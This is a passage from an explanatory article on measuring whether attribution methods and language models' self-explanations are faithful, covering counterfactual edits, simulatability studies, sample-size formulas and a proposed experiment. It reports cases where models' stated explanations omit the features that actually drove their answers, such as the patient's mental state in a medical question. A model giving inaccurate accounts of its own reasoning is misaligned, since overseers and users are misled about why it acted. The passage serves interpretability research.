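| The activity they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be determined, and its explanations cited the ambiguous tasks. When the edits removed mentions of the men's wealth, it often named the man who was asking for help. On a medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

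These experiments tested explanations in words, but the same effects could serve as labels for testing importance scores. These effects meet the condition that ordinary highlights fail, and fluent edits avoid much of the problem of strange inputs. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested this on news texts with an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Only about 5% of the fluently edited texts were less probable than 99% of the originals, compared with at least 86% of the texts that had words replaced by mask or unknown-word tokens. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, hardly any texts of either kind were that improbable, so the advantage depends on the model.

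Measured effects also have weaknesses as labels. An effect depends on how the input is changed, so deleting the men's wealth and swapping it between them measure different things. GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when editing. To reduce noise, Matton and colleagues also estimated each effect partly from similar concepts in other questions, so an input's label depends partly on those questions. Some influences don't belong to any word or concept. For example, Ye and colleagues found that reordering the paragraphs of a passage often changed the model's answer.

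The most serious weakness of labels made by changing one feature at a time is that they aren't independent of leave-one-out, which does nearly the same thing and misses redundant features in the same way. Ye and colleagues partly avoided this by changing both descriptions in some of their edits. A good set of labels needs such joint edits wherever two features carry the same information.

### Predicting the model's next answer

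*Simulatability* is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested it on new questions. For example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it answered that it was not.

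For each explanation of a yes/no answer, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions. Three people then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. *Precision*, the share of implied answers that matched the answers the model actually gave, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations. Noise in the plausibility ratings can't fully explain this, because different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.388 with each other.

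A precision of 80% on yes/no questions overstates how much an explanation helps, since people could have guessed many of the answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and counts only the improvement. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this with 28 people and GPT-4's explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a net gain of about 15 correct guesses out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

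The gain also depended on the new question. It was 6 points when the question supplied extra facts and −2 points when GPT-3.5 had written it. Results also differ between predictors. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model's ordinary explanations did not help any of five language models predict its behaviour. Explanations from specially trained versions helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations helped for every model it evaluated. It drew its new inputs from existing data, such as heart disease records, whereas the negative result concerned unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts.

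These five studies tested explanations in words. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution scores on images in experiments with 1,150 people, and found that each method's usefulness varied widely across three realistic scenarios.

Simulatability is therefore better as a second outcome than as the answer key, because it tests the explanation and the reader together. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could use to predict anything. An accurate list of scores could also be less useful for prediction, because two redundant words and two jointly necessary words can have equal scores.

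### Which inputs to include

As in the earlier 100-case example, only inputs where the model departs from what people would mark can separate a faithful method from one that imitates people. A test needs two kinds of these inputs. In the first, the model relies on something reviewers would not mark, as when GPT-4o relied on the men's wealth. These inputs catch methods that leave out unexpected evidence. In the second, a conspicuous feature has no effect, like "documentary" in the film question. These catch methods that score features highly because they look important. A sample with only the first kind would reward a method that gives odd words high scores in every input.

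A random sample may contain too few inputs on which people and the model disagree. Suppose two methods differ in precision by 0.5 on these inputs and not at all on others. The average difference is 0.05 if these inputs make up a tenth of the sample, and 0.25 if they make up half. Including more of them makes the methods much easier to compare, but the averages no longer describe ordinary inputs. Researchers should report results separately for the two kinds of input, and weight those results by how common each kind is before making a general claim.

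### Chance, reviewers and sample size

If the labels cover 10 of the 40 words in a text, a method that selects words at random has an expected precision of 10/40, or 0.25. If it selects 10 words, its precision will still be 0.4 or higher on about one text in five, so a few good examples are very weak evidence that a method agrees with the labels.

Disagreement among reviewers limits the grade that even a perfect method can expect. Suppose 10 words really are decisive, and each reviewer finds 8 of them and marks 2 wrong ones at random. A perfect method will have a precision of 0.80 against either reviewer. The reviewers will share about 6.5 words with each other, for a precision of 0.65. After the correction for chance, these figures are 0.73 and 0.54, and 0.54 is the square of 0.73. So if *A* is the corrected agreement between two reviewers with independent errors of this kind, the highest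 corrected grade to expect against one of them is

$$\sqrt{A}.$$

A method can therefore agree with reviewers more than the reviewers agree with each other. Something like this happened in Chen and colleagues' study when people and GPT-4 inferred a model's choices between two responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.265 between people and 0.296 between GPT-4 and people. The formula gives a limit of about 0.51 when kappa between people is 0.265. The limit is 0.71 for the yes/no questions, where kappa between people was 0.504.

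The formula fails if reviewers make the same mistakes. Ten people might all mark "great nap" in the film example, but their perfect agreement would not be evidence that the model used "nap".

The number of inputs depends on how small a difference matters. If two methods score the same inputs, the standard deviation of the difference in their grades is *σ*, and the smallest difference worth detecting is *δ*, then the sample needs about

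$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

inputs. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With *σ* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.05, the answer is 283 when calculated without rounding. For a difference of 0.10 it is 71.

Delaunay had 300 inputs in each dataset, enough to compare one pair of methods, but compared scores with human highlights on at most 60. If *σ* was 0.3 there too, that comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.11 or more, and leave-one-out and LIME differed by 0.01. Comparing four methods with each other takes six comparisons, and dividing the 5% false-positive rate among them raises the number of inputs needed from 283 to 436.

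Tests with human predictors can need many more observations. If an explanation changes whether a guess is right in a fifth of cases, detecting a net gain of 2 percentage points, like Hong and Roth's, would take about 3,900 pairs of guesses.

### A proposed study

The experiment proposed here combines parts of the studies above. It would compare leave-one-out, KernelSHAP, the norm of the plain gradient and integrated gradients on one open-weight classifier.

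1. **State the question.** For example: would the model's answer become less likely if this phrase said something else plausible? Shanklin and colleagues argue that a test has to match what the explanation claims, so the reviewers, the edits and the grading should all use this wording.
2. **Write the edits.** Collect about 1,100 texts of around 40 words and divide each into about ten phrases. A language model other than the classifier drafts six realistic alternatives for each phrase, along with joint edits for phrases that repeat the same information. People who have not seen any scores check a random sample.
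3. **Collect highlights.** For each text, three reviewers see only the text and the correct label. Three others have first watched the classifier answer edited versions of different texts. Nobody sees a score.
4. **Choose the inputs.** Run the classifier on half of the edits. Select 220 texts where the ordinary highlights match the measured effects, 110 where an unmarked phrase has a large effect, and 110 where a marked phrase has almost none.
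5. **Fix the labels.** Use the other half of the edits to label these 440 texts, with a threshold chosen in advance, such as an average fall of 0.1 in the probability of the original answer. The separate half matters because selecting extreme results would otherwise select lucky noise too.
6. **Compute the scores.** Grade each method by precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of labelled words. Include random scores, scores from an untrained copy of the classifier, and the ordinary highlights as if they were a method. Add about 50 texts with planted cues, after checking that the classifier relies on them.
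7. **Test predictions.** New participants predict the classifier's answers to edits they have not seen, first without scores and then with either real or shuffled ones.

If *σ* is 0.3, the study could detect a difference of 0.05 between any two methods with 440 inputs, and about 0.10 within a group of 110. The edits would take the most resources, since 1,100 texts with ten phrases each and six alternatives per phrase require 66,000 edits, before any joint edits. The figure of 1,100 is also based on the assumption that each kind of mismatch occurs in at least a tenth of the texts, so a small pilot should come first.

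The table lists the main patterns and what each would mean. "Match" means agreement that is clearly better than chance and, for human marks, close to the limit set by how well reviewers agree with each other.

| Scores and measured effects | Highlights and measured effects | Scores and highlights | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | match | The method is right, and the model uses the evidence people expect. |
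| match | differ | differ | The method is right about a model that uses unexpected evidence. |
| differ | match | differ | The reviewers are right about the model and the method is wrong. |
| differ | differ | match | The method and the reviewers make the same mistake about the model. |
| differ | differ | differ | The method may be wrong, or the labels may be bad. |

A test of agreement alone would score the first and fourth patterns highest and could not tell them apart. The planted cues help with the last pattern. If a method finds the cues but differs from the measured effects, the edits are the first thing to suspect. If it also misses the cues, the method is probably at fault.

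The same labels can be used to test a faithfulness metric such as comprehensiveness. For each text and each pair of attribution methods, the test is whether the metric ranks the method that better matches the measured effects higher. A metric that does so half the time is no better than chance. If it succeeds only when the better method is leave-one-out, it probably favours that method because both work by deleting words.

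The measured effects of the edits can also be used to check the reviewers' marks. If reviewers who watched the classifier match those effects much better than the others, their marks could replace some of the edits in later studies of the same model. If they do no better, watching the classifier didn't help, and their marks are ordinary highlights that took more work to collect.

The predictions show whether correct scores help a reader. If a method matches the measured effects but people predict no better with it, the scores are probably right but leave out something people need, such as how the features combine. If shuffled scores help as much as real ones, the improvement came from rereading the text.
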